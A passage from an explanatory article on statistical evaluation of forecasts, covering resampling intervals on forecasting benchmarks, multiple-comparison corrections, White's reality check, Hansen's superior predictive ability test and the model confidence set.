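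On TIME, seven of Wen and colleagues' 14 intervals exclude 1. The model whose MASE was 2 per cent above Timer-S1's on GIFT-Eval had a MASE 4.4 per cent below Timer-S1's on TIME, with an interval for the ratio of 0.916 to 0.990. A second version of their model, trained on more data, had a ratio of 0.986 to the first, with an interval of 0.975 to 0.995.

That last interval is narrow because two versions of one model tend to have large errors on the same tasks, so most of the variation cancels. The interval for Liu and colleagues' 1.5 per cent gain over TimesFM 3.0 may also be narrow, because their system uses that model internally. A gap of that size between unrelated models would be much less convincing.

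Resampling tasks shows how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the benchmark. It can't show how the result would change if the developers retrained the model from a different random start, and Wen and colleagues trained each full-scale version only once. Resampling also treats the clusters as independent draws from a wider population of tasks, but people chose the datasets, and several may cover the same unusual period, such as the pandemic.

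The number of tasks can therefore greatly overstate the evidence. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) generates 37,665 tasks from 100 simulated series. Resampling those tasks one by one would give intervals that are far too narrow, because hundreds of tasks come from each series.

Wen and colleagues also note that they did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. A simple adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 14 comparisons on TIME would need a p-value below 0.0036. Based on approximate p-values calculated from the intervals, only two results meet this threshold, both for the second version against Timer-S1.

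### A hundred ratios and ten asterisks

The same problem affects any large results table. If a table has 100 ratios, each tested at the 10 per cent level, and no model really differs from the benchmark, about ten ratios will have asterisks. With two-sided tests, roughly five of these will be below one. If the tests were independent, the chance of no asterisks would be less than one in 30,000.

In practice, the tests are rarely independent, because the candidates forecast the same outcomes and often use similar data. The expected number of asterisks is still ten, but the actual number varies more. One episode in which the benchmark did badly can produce thirty asterisks, while another sample might have none.

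The full figure in the US inflation study by Chernis and colleagues has 171 ratios. If no forecast truly differed from the benchmark in accuracy, about 17 ratios would have at least one asterisk, but fewer than two would have three asterisks. The few rows reproduced at the start contain seven ratios with three asterisks. Chance would rarely produce so many in independent tests, but these tests cover the same 92 quarters and the same inflation surge, so they are much weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be.

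Selection also makes the best result look better than it is. Suppose every candidate has a true ratio of one and the logarithm of each estimated ratio has a standard error of 0.05. The best of ten independent candidates would typically have an estimated ratio of about 0.93, and the best of 100 about 0.88. An author who reported only the best of the 100 would appear to have found a 12 per cent improvement.

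### Testing the best of many

In *Reality Check and Predictive Ability Tests for Forecast Evaluation*, Jedrzejewska (2026) warns users of her software that separate Diebold-Mariano tests do not control for multiple comparisons. Her example data contain 14 competing forecasts, and 14 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 51 per cent chance of producing at least one false rejection.

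Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests the best candidate against what the best of many would achieve by luck. Its null hypothesis is that no candidate has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The statistic is the largest advantage in the table:

V = the largest value of −√P × d̄ₖ over all candidates k.

To find how large V would be by chance, the analyst resamples the evaluation periods many times. Each resample uses the same periods for every candidate, which preserves the correlation between candidates, and draws periods in blocks to preserve correlation over time. *Profitability of simple technical trading rules of Chinese stock exchange indexes* (2015) uses blocks of random length to test trading rules against buying and holding shares.

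In each resample, the analyst then subtracts each candidate's actual average differential from its resampled one, so that every candidate matches the benchmark on average, and records the largest remaining advantage. The p-value is the share of resamples in which that advantage exceeds V.

The search can raise the required evidence considerably. If all the candidates had independent, normally distributed DM statistics, the best one would have to pass these values in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

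| Candidates | DM statistic must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.64 |
| 10 | −2.57 |
| 57 | −3.12 |
| 100 | −3.28 |

If all 100 candidates were nearly identical, the value would stay close to −1.64, because trying them all would give barely more chance of a lucky result than trying one. Resampling automatically adjusts for similarity among the candidates, but the Bonferroni correction doesn't.

White's test treats every candidate as if it were as good as the benchmark, so adding bad candidates with noisy losses makes it harder for a good one to be significant. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability addresses this by dividing each candidate's advantage by its standard error and preventing clearly inferior candidates from affecting the p-value. *Profitability of simple stationary technical trading rules with high-frequency data* (2017) describes Hansen's test as more powerful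 in most circumstances. The paper also uses a stepwise extension to identify which candidates beat the benchmark, since a rejection shows only that at least one does.

*Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) applies White's test with Hansen's modification to calls arriving at call centres. It treats different models in turn as the benchmark and asks whether the best alternative is more accurate, using 999 resamples and blocks of 29 days. These are its p-values for two of the models, each under three settings of the loss:

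| Benchmark | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M0 | Below 0.05 in all three | Below 0.05 in two, 0.05 to 0.10 in one | At least 0.10 in all three |
| Model M1 | Below 0.05 in two, 0.05 to 0.10 in one | Below 0.05 in all three | Below 0.05 in all three |

At least one alternative was therefore better than M0 one day ahead, even after accounting for the search over many alternatives. There was no good evidence that any alternative beat M0 four weeks ahead. At least one alternative was better than M1 at almost every horizon.

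### The model confidence set

Some comparisons have no natural benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the analyst removes the worst model and tests the rest again, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, a 90 per cent set contains the best model at least 90 per cent of the time.

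*Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026) uses this procedure with 5,000 resamples for daily forecasts of financial losses. It keeps a model in the 90 per cent set if the model's p-value is at least 0.10, and in the 75 per cent set if it is at least 0.25. The 75 per cent set is therefore stricter, although some readers may expect a higher percentage to mean a harder test.

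In *VARX-L* (2015), which forecasts Canadian macroeconomic series, the 85 per cent set excluded every model that used only the series' own past, at both horizons. The paper concludes that the additional predictors helped. This result is more informative than an asterisk on one favoured model because it covers a whole class of alternatives.

A large confidence set usually means that the data can't distinguish between the models, much as a wide interval means that the data can't estimate a ratio precisely. With 40 quarters and serially correlated losses, bad models may remain in the set along with good ones. The resampling also needs blocks long enough to capture the correlation, and a short sample contains few such blocks.

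None of these procedures account for candidates that the researcher tried but didn't report. If an author tested 200 specifications and reported the best ten, a reality check on those ten would still make the winner look too good. The most reliable remedy is to choose one specification using earlier data and score it on later outcomes. Liu and colleagues separate the data this way, and their results show that selection on past data doesn't guarantee a gain. When their agent proposed the same number of candidates without learning from past errors, the selected versions had an average MASE ratio of 0.650 on TIME, worse than the unmodified model's 0.640.
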